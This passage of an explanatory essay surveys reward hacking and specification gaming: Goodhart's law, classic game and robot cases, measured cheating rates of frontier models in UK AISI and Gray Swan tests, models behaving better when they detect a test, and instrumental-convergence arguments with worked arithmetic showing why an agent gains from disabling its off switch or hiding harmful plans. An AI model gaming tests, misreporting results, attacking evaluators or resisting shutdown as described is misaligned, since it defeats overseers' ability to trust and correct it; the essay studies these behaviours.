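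For the same reason, shaping can't fix a wrong base reward. If taking arms from living people earns a reward of 5,000 and asking donors earns 40, a potential adds the same number to both. The gap is still 4,960, and a well-chosen potential would only help the agent learn the violent policy sooner.

### Goodhart's law and its forms

These results are often grouped under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe.

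Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get tall players, but probably not the best ones. This is the mildest form, because the team can allow for the expected error.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the correlation held. Among transplant programmes that rely on donors, a longer log of arms probably does mean more patients helped. But 5,000 arms is far more than donors could supply, so ordinary programmes don't show how a log that long came about. Checking typical cases more carefully does not help, because the correlation did hold in them.

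Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that learns to grade answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the program may reward length, and selecting for high grades then yields longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. According to the paper, the models in its experiments were too weak to do this, and its measurements might not carry over to stronger models.

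The harm done by selecting for a high score on an imperfect measure depends partly on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, where huge errors are extremely rare, Goodhart's law is very weak. Suppose instead that a thousand clinics report how many patients they helped. The true figures are all below 50, but one clinic has typed 10,000 by mistake. Choosing the clinic with the highest figure selects the one with the typing error, which is probably no better than average. When large discrepancies are common enough compared with large differences in the goal, the paper finds that, among the top scores, the goal even tends to fall as the measure rises.

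*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, provided that the true reward is bounded and that more optimisation shifts choices towards higher proxy scores in a regular way. The expected true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout or, as in the recommender table, rise to a peak and then fall. Designers could stop at the peak, but they would need some measure of the true reward to find it.

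### Must a small error cost nearly everything?

Some writers draw a much stronger conclusion from extremal Goodhart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by goals without a detailed inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". In one of his examples, an agent whose goal includes everything people value except their dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single perfect experience, repeated forever.

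Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Suppose a slightly wrong goal and the right one agree about a limited range of familiar outcomes. A very powerful optimiser pursuing the wrong goal searches a far larger range, where the two goals no longer agree. The outcome it selects there is no better by the right goal than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to anybody.

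The claim that the agreement breaks down completely needs the most support. Carlsmith notes that someone would have to explain when and why this happens, and he doesn't regard the argument as airtight. Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish a complete breakdown, since it guarantees only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive unlimited losses, but for a goal that leaves out a whole feature in a world with limited resources. A goal that gives every feature a slightly wrong weight is a different case. In the recommender example, a proxy that included all four features but gave revenue 10% too much weight would reach a utility of about 19.98 out of a possible 20.

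Carlsmith also reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Deleting boredom removes an entire component of human values, but other small changes might have much less effect.

Carlsmith objects that the argument also applies to people. People disagree about pleasure, fairness and whether a happy life in a simulation is worth having. If every small difference were ruinous under extreme optimisation, almost anyone's ideal future would be worthless to almost everyone else. He thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would, which suggests that some differences matter much less than the argument implies. He adds that much of the danger depends on assuming that one agent has complete control of the future. People with different values already live together, partly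 because none of them has that much power.

### From a proxy that an agent can game to one that it will

Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely an agent is to find them. This includes harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot's reward when some policy would solve climate change but leave the plates dirty. No one needs to worry that training will steer the robot away from that policy. They suggest ignoring differences below some threshold, or weighting each pair by the chance that training will encounter it.

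*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, 2025) gives a less strict definition. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one already in use. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This excludes the dishwasher's missed opportunity, but a tiny loss still counts the same as a disaster.

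Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale for the size of the loss. It runs from the baseline value, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent, to the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, the unrelated outcome could be a random jumble of blocks, with no city but also none of the monstrous buildings that a malicious agent might put up. In a small grid world, they calculate a baseline of about 7.8 and an unrelated value of 0. An agent that achieves 7 has done some harm, like a robot that knocks over a vase, and one that achieves 0.8 has destroyed about 90% of the baseline value.

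None of these definitions predicts where a trained agent will fall on that scale, because that depends on which policies its training reaches and how hard it optimises. Researchers therefore have to train agents and observe what they do.

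## Cases in games, robots and language models

Researchers have observed many trained agents gaming their scores, and a few older programs did so without reinforcement learning. The best-known cases did little harm beyond wasting an experiment. They fall into four types: rewards that an agent could collect repeatedly, measurements of the wrong feature, fooled sensors, and credit that a program assigned itself for work it had not done.

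### Rewards an agent can collect again and again

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI reported that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer in a large circle, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

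The boat could keep scoring by circling because the lagoon never ran out of targets. In a made-up example, one boat hits 60 targets on its way to the finish and then stops scoring. Another boat circles and hits three targets every ten seconds, so it reaches the same total after 200 seconds and keeps scoring. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing because its researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race. Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps toward a goal. If the points had depended on changes in a potential, as in the bicycle example, a full circle would have added nothing to the score.

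A soccer-playing robot failed in the same way. Because possession matters in soccer, David Andre and Astro Teller added a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Every touch earned the same reward whether or not it helped the team, and vibrating produced more touches than passing or shooting could. The arms agent that borrows an arm, returns it and borrows it again would be exploiting its reward in the same way. The evidence for the robot is weaker than for the boat, since *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an online list with readers' comments, gives the source of the story as a personal communication to Stuart Russell.

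### Measuring the wrong feature

In a 2017 Lego experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red block on top of a blue one. Krakovna and colleagues report that the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That face is one block's height above the table when the red block is on the blue one, but it is about as high when the red block lies upside down on the table. The arm flipped the block, which is much easier than lifting it and lining it up with another.

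A single flip satisfied the measurement, so the agent, unlike the boat, did not need to repeat anything. Krakovna and colleagues write that a fuller specification would also have to require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily miss one of these conditions before they have seen the trick, though each is obvious afterward.

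The same fault can come from mistakes in data entry. A commenter on *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes a school timetabling program that had to minimise how far students walked between two buildings a kilometre apart. The user entered the distances between rooms but forgot the cafeteria in one building, so the program treated it as zero metres from everywhere. It produced a timetable with a total walking distance of zero by its own calculation, in which students always passed between the buildings through the cafeteria. The user spotted this quickly, but another mistake took longer to notice. A user had wrongly assigned the school's music room to a teacher, and the program left the room empty whenever that teacher had classes at a school ten kilometres away.

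### Fooling the sensor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Each world has a reward, which the agent receives, and a second score, the performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures how well the agent does what the designers want.

In one of these worlds the agent waters tomato plants, which dry out at random. The designers want watered plants, but the reward counts the plants that look watered to the agent. One cell of the grid distorts the agent's view so that every plant looks watered. An agent that stays there collects the full reward without walking from plant to plant, while the real plants dry out. In the terms of the arms example, this comes close to reward tampering, because the agent corrupts the information used to calculate its reward.

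Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on their test worlds. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but neither did well on the hidden score in the worlds where the two differed. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for noticing that its reward is incomplete. They had also built the distorting cell on purpose, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such loopholes occur by accident. Human observers can be fooled too. A simulated hand won approval for grasping a ball by hovering between the ball and the camera.

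### Claiming credit

The oldest of these cases comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 to discover useful heuristics, or rules of thumb. Eurisko gave each heuristic a number called Worth, which rose when the heuristic created valuable concepts. During one run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising even though it did nothing useful. The heuristic searched for the new concepts with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator.

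Lenat wanted heuristics that produced good ideas, but the program measured whose name appeared beside them. A heuristic could therefore get credit with far less work by putting its name on an existing idea than by producing a new one. The concepts were real and some may have been valuable, so checking their quality would not have revealed the false credit. An agent rewarded for acquiring arms could similarly re-register other programmes' deliveries under its own account.

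The systems in these classic cases didn't need to understand what their designers meant. They used trial and error, or searched through possible timetables, and kept whatever scored better.

### What a list of striking cases leaves out

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and from other researchers. The collection shows that the problem occurs across many kinds of task, but it can't show how common the problem is, because it leaves out experiments that worked as intended. The failure rate would be one in ten if the 60 examples came from 600 experiments, but one in 100,000 if they came from six million.

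Lists of such cases also tend to include good stories, some of which turn out to be wrong or doubtful. *Examples of AI’s behaving badly* includes computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous that seemed to have invented superweapons. A commenter traced this to an ordinary networking bug, which one of the game's programmers had explained in a forum post, and found no sign that the ships had learned anything. Other commenters discuss an old story about a neural network that was meant to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise cloudy weather instead. One found a video of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky telling a version with different details, and several suspected the story was an urban legend.

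Larger collections have the same weakness. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents, gathered from public posts and labelled by a language model. It describes them as reports, not verified events. The model classified 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking and rated 3.4% of all the incidents as severe. These percentages are shares of complaints and don't measure how often agents cheat, because people have little reason to post when an agent does its job and can't report cheating they didn't notice.

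*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) estimated how often agents misbehave in ordinary use by examining 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Around 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the agents of Transluce, the organisation behind the study, so other users' agents may behave differently. Misrepresenting success is also a broader category than gaming a score.

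### Language models that go around the task

Unlike a game-playing agent, which learns from the points it receives, a language model in a test usually receives no points. It reads an instruction and acts through tools such as a command line, and somebody checks the result after it stops. Models can game this check as agents can game a score, but that does not by itself show that reinforcement learning taught them to seek reward.

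In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked models to win against a powerful chess engine. The models played through a command line on the computer that ran the game. The researchers wanted to see whether a model would play chess or look for another way to win. A model could, for example, rewrite the file that stored the position of the pieces so that its side was already winning. Playing honestly almost guaranteed defeat, so tampering with the game was the only practical way to win.

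Reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, which write out intermediate steps before they act, often tried to hack the game without any hint. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. "Win" is arguably an ambiguous instruction for a program with full access to the computer, and a person might take it as an invitation to be clever. The experiment also tests models in only one artificial situation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call it a toy setting and built eight settings of their own, five of which involve no coding.

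In the sales setting, the model works through its email on the last day of the quarter and records confirmed sales. There are too few valid sales to meet its quota, but the messages also describe invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or a deal with too large a discount. A model that meets the quota has gamed the task, because it must have recorded invalid sales. In a data-entry setting, the file for one assignment is empty, and the model knows that an automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

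Two of the settings use a comparison to separate gaming from ordinary error. In one, an email assistant decides whether its user should read or ignore each message, and one message recommends replacing an assistant with a better product. The product would replace the email assistant in half of the versions and an assistant for the messaging program Slack in the other half. If a model hid the message in 30% of runs when its own replacement was at stake and in 10% of runs when it was not, its gaming rate would be 20%. Subtracting the second rate removes cases where the model hides such messages because they look like advertising. Similarly, a customer-service setting tests whether the model withholds a link for rating its performance more often from angry customers than from friendly ones.

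Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models are now several generations old, but the finding that gaming extends to sales records and customer ratings matters for later tests, most of which concern software.

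### The UK test and Gray Swan's tracker

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. A model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network, within a defined scope and under set rules. Finding the flag is meant to show hacking skill, but a model that finds it on the internet hasn't shown that skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal and either falls outside the scope or breaks the rules.

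The institute published its results in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (67 runs), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8% (37 runs). If the runs were independent, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but not the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

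Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked computers outside the exercise, and some probed the testing software in case it leaked the flag. One evaluation was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model tried to reach AISI's testing infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently in search of answers.

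AISI used another language model to review every run, and adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute presents its rates as lower bounds. Asking the models directly would have worked less well, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

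Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, released a wider comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for 20 models, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

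| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, is the source of the two Claude rates and the one for Grok. It also reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the best seven places. An average over scenarios can hide a high rate in one of them. A model with a rate of 0.8% might cheat very rarely in every scenario, or it might cheat in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference would matter a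 great deal to someone who planned to use the model for a task like that one scenario.

### Why the rates differ from test to test

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's test, but their rates are higher and differ from each other on a benchmark that a group called Goodhart Labs is still developing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on that benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

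Cheating rates are hard to compare partly because they are calculated in different ways. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under the basic prompt, the models passed 41.5% of runs, but only 26.1% without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of runs under that prompt, which is 37.1% of their passes. Either figure could accurately be reported as "the cheating rate". AISI's rates are different again because they count attempts, including those that failed.

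The measured rate of cheating also depends on how it is detected. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The models, the prompts and the thoroughness of the search all differed from those in the later study. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks whose use a program can detect automatically. This gives a dependable count of how often models use the planted loopholes, but not of how often they use loopholes they find themselves.

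Tests also differ in how much reason a model has to cheat. Suppose a model never cheats on tasks it can solve honestly, and cheats half of the time on tasks it can't. It will cheat on 5% of the tasks in a test where it can solve 90% of them, and on 40% in a test where it can solve only 20%, although it follows the same rule in both. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports evidence of a similar pattern, in which models that no longer cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder variants. Palisade's chess game and AISI's misconfigured task are extreme cases, because the model had little or no chance of succeeding honestly.

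Small changes in wording can also make models cheat less or more. Kouremetis tried telling models to solve the challenge legitimately, and then tried a harsher prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Under the harsher prompt, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Yet eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more than before, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the testing infrastructure. Rogero reprints an older result from the evaluation group METR, in which a model hacked its task in 80% of runs under the original prompt and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR's figures for these wordings are all multiples of 5%, which would fit as few as 20 runs each, so the rise may be noise, but the request did not stop the hacking.

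These differences explain why studies disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. Rogero cites one study that found they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, another that found the same except for Claude models, and a third that found more capable models cheat less. AISI saw no clear trend. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy organisation, and much of the survey is a selection of striking incidents, so Rogero's acknowledgement that the evidence is mixed deserves more weight than the examples.

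### What the low rates of some new models show

Only results from the same test can show that the rate has fallen, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in the UK test and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's do not show that OpenAI's models became sixteen times more honest in four months. In Gray Swan's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash is at 62.8% and two models of the next generation are at 8.0% and 18.6%, though these may differ in size and purpose as well as age. In one environment that peralice used, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%.

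The low rates show that a highly capable model need not cheat often on tests of this kind. AISI draws a similar conclusion from its figures and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models must cheat more. They are presumably better at finding loopholes, but a model can find a loophole without exploiting it.

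A lower rate could have several explanations. Developers may have trained models to respect the purpose of a task in general. They may have trained models to avoid familiar loopholes, which would offer little protection against new ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a private item can still contain a familiar type of loophole. Or the models may get stuck less often. In the invented example above, if a model improved from solving 90% of the tasks to solving 98%, its cheating rate would fall from 5% to 1% without the model becoming any more honest.

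Fable 5.2's cheating rate was close to zero in almost every environment of the Goodhart Labs benchmark, but the details suggest caution. Peralice at first took the remaining cases for errors by the automatic grader, because the model's explanations looked honest. However, the code used different numbers from the ones in the explanation, and the difference changed what the solution did. Fable 5.2 also exploited known flaws in a separate programming task, where peralice had raised the target score so that the model could not easily reach it. Peralice has the impression that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 does, but calls the whole exercise, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

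### Models that recognise a test

A low rate is also hard to interpret when a model may detect that it is being tested. Leike and colleagues built this problem into another of their grid worlds. A supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. A short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only if the supervisor is present, so the highest-scoring policy is to take that route only when the supervisor is absent. Their real-world example is the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

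Peralice tested Fable 5.2 for something similar by adding one line to the start of a prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The environment was a honeypot, a task in which the testers had deliberately placed a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice had chosen this line because it seemed the most revealing of several changes tried on earlier models, and describes Fable 5.2 as apparently the first model whose cheating depends on whether someone tells it about the test.

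The drop has at least two possible explanations. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it believes that someone is watching, in which case test results would overstate its honesty in use. Or the line may work as an instruction. If a model is unsure whether a shortcut is acceptable, the line indicates that the testers care about conduct, much as Kouremetis's warnings specified what the testers would not accept. Adding a single line can't show which explanation is right. After a reader's comment, Peralice has since withdrawn the post's original title, which called the model "Very, Very Paranoid".

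Even the 34% may be too low as an estimate of what the model would do if it suspected nothing, because it could have recognised the honeypot in some runs without any hint. Suppose it did so in 40% of them and then cheated at the lower rate of 7%. To produce an overall rate of 34%, it must have cheated in 52% of the remaining runs:

0.4 × 7% + 0.6 × 52% = 34%

The 40% is a guess, and the true share could be anywhere from zero upwards. Developers have begun to measure how often such recognition occurs. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. For three earlier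 models, the figure was between 32% and 36%.

A model's belief that it is in a test could make its choices better or worse, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Running the same tasks with and without a cue, as peralice did, would measure part of it. The effect is harder to measure when a model works out from the task alone that it is in a test, because the testers would need a version of the task that the model could not tell apart from real work.

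## Why different goals call for the same means

Most of the agents in these cases gained only a score. The boat in the lagoon could not save money or disable an off switch, because its game contained neither. But when an agent works towards a goal for years in the open world, almost anything that makes it more capable now helps it to score later. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the transcript, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that unless its designers take great care, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

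*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis and added that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. An agent can use such means without feeling any urge to, as with the tax return in Bostrom's example. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares them to plane tickets, which passengers buy only because they want to go somewhere.

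The argument is easiest to check with agents whose goals have nothing in common. Suppose one agent earns a point for each human arm it acquires, another for each paperclip it makes, and another for each digit of pi it computes. (Writers dispute the lesson that the paperclip story was first meant to teach, but here the machine is simply an agent that makes as many paperclips as it can.)

### Staying in operation and keeping the same goal

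A chess robot can't play chess after someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to his friends. The same reasoning applies to the other agents, because a machine that is off can't acquire arms, make paperclips or compute digits.

Many of the precautions are the same too. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects such systems to store their data in several places, defend themselves against intruders and make copies of themselves. A backup computer in another city would suit all three agents equally well. He also argues that the chess robot could kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, because its goal gives murder no negative weight.

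Survival can matter less to software than this suggests. If an exact copy of the pi agent were running elsewhere, the agent would lose little if engineers scrapped its computer. Bostrom therefore considers it more fundamental for an agent to preserve its final goal than to preserve itself. If the designers replaced the arms agent's goal halfway through a run, it would miss out on as many arms as if they had shut it down then. The pi agent would likewise compute fewer digits of pi if they switched it to another number.

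An agent sometimes has reason to change its final goal. Omohundro notes that an agent facing certain shutdown may accept a change that preserves part of its goal. The arms agent, for example, would rather have a reward that counts both arms and legs than stop altogether. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its commitments, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. The argument for preserving goals also doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an agent should revise whenever it learns of a better way to reach its final goal.

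### Improving itself and acquiring resources

An agent uses resources once to improve its efficiency and benefits for as long as it runs, so Omohundro expects agents to look for improvements early. Like the donor registry, an upgrade gains the agent more points than it gave up to make it if the run is long enough, whether the points are for arms, paperclips or digits.

The arms agent would gain from studying transplant law, the paperclip maximiser from metallurgy and the pi agent from better formulas, but all three would gain from faster computation and better predictions of what people will do. Bostrom notes that more intelligence does not always help. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. He also mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

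The resources an agent needs also depend on its goal. The pi agent mainly needs computers and electricity, the paperclip maximiser needs steel, and the arms agent needs couriers and cold storage. Money is useful to all three because it can buy all of these. Bostrom argues that advanced technology would make ordinary matter and energy similarly useful, because an agent could turn them into almost anything. Without that technology, extra materials may not be worth acquiring. For example, a pi agent that owned a steel mill today could do little with it except sell it.

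Arbital gives an example of how someone could recognize that a thing was built for a purpose without knowing the builders' goal. An explorer who found huge metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet would guess that some intelligence had built them. The explorer could not tell whether the builders made cars or computers, but making either would require moving materials and energy.

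An agent won't necessarily take a step just because it would help. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco with a $20,000 ticket but can buy another for $400. The expensive ticket is better than staying at home, but it isn't the best option. This weakens one of Omohundro's examples, in which a chess robot's need for money leads it to rob banks. Robbery would also have to be better than earning or borrowing the money, given the chance that the police stop the robot. An agent that nobody could stop wouldn't face that risk, and Arbital argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would ignore property rights if it could make more paperclips that way.

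Secrecy can be useful for similar reasons. Even without a penalty for recorded injuries, the arms agent could have a reason to hide injuries, because reports of them might lead its designers to shut it down. A pi agent that had taken over other people's computers would have the same reason to hide the takeover. Arbital therefore predicts that agents will hide facts that would lead programmers to change the agents' goals, and that unfriendly agents will pretend to be friendly.

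Such an agent could also behave well for a long time. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to compute digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as this yields more digits, and turns against them once it expects to compute more without them. Its good behavior while cooperating would be poor evidence of how it would act after that point.

### Which part of the arms example shows convergence

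The arms agent's pursuit of money, secrecy and continued operation is an example of instrumental convergence, because all three would also help the other two agents. Taking arms from living people is not evidence for convergence, because it is a direct way for this agent to score. The calculation that favoured this policy needed no assumption about what other agents would do.

| Step | Arms agent | Paperclip maximiser | Pi agent |
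|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in operation | More time to acquire arms | More time to make paperclips | More time to compute digits |
| Get money | Pays for couriers and dealers | Pays for steel | Pays for computers |
| Hide harmful plans | Avoids shutdown or a new goal | Avoids shutdown or a new goal | Avoids shutdown or a new goal |
| Take arms from living people | Two points per victim | No points | No points |

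The paperclip maximiser can also harm people, but only because they are in its way or because it can use them as raw material. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. But a human body contains only about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four ordinary paperclips, so a machine with access to scrap metal would have little reason to start with people. The arms agent has a reason to harm people as soon as it is able to, because they have the arms it is rewarded for acquiring.

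A deadline shows the difference between the two kinds of reason. Suppose the arms agent and the pi agent will both stop for good at midnight, whatever they do. Neither gains anything from money it can't spend by then or from protecting itself against a shutdown next week. The pi agent then has little reason to do anything except compute digits, but the arms agent still gains two points from anyone whose arms it can take before midnight.

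Access to other people's systems can also serve many goals. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were looking for the answers to an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This fits the idea of access as a means, but it does not show that the models would seek access for most other goals.

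### What avoiding shutdown is worth

How strongly an agent is motivated to avoid shutdown depends on how much it expects to lose. Suppose the arms agent gains 10 arms a step and its run lasts for 1,000 steps. If nothing interrupts it, it will acquire 10,000 arms. Now suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that someone shuts it down permanently. The agent reaches the second step with a probability of 0.99, the third with a probability of 0.99², and so on. The number of arms it can expect is therefore:

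10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹⁹) = 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The agent faces a 1% risk at every step, so on average it completes only about 100 steps, and its chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 23,000. Removing the risk would be worth up to about 9,000 arms. Even reducing it to 0.1% a step would raise the expected total from 1,000 arms to about 6,300.

Disabling the off switch would be worthwhile for the agent even if it took a long time. Suppose it takes 100 steps, during which the agent acquires no arms and still faces the 1% risk of being switched off at each step. The agent has a 37% chance of disabling the switch in time. If it succeeds, it can acquire 9,000 arms in the remaining 900 steps, so this plan yields about 3,300 arms on average, more than three times as many as leaving the switch alone.

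In a shorter run, the same risk matters much less.

| Steps in the run | Arms with no shutdown risk | Expected arms with a 1% risk per step | Most that prevention is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 634 | 366 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Heavy discounting has a similar effect to a short run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent values the full 1,000 steps at only 100 arms if there is no risk of shutdown and about 92 if there is. Preventing shutdown is then worth about 8 arms, because the agent gives almost no weight to later losses.

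None of these figures depends on what the agent earns points for. An agent that makes 10 paperclips or computes 10 digits a step would have the same figures. The cause of the shutdown doesn't matter either. The arms agent would gain as much from preventing a 1% risk of a power cut as from preventing a 1% risk that its designers notice the harm it is doing and shut it down.

### The argument about the coffee robot

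Stuart Russell makes the point about shutdown with a robot that "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". In a 2019 Facebook exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a toy problem in which the robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell observed that the robot's best policy includes pressing the button, although nobody has given it hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

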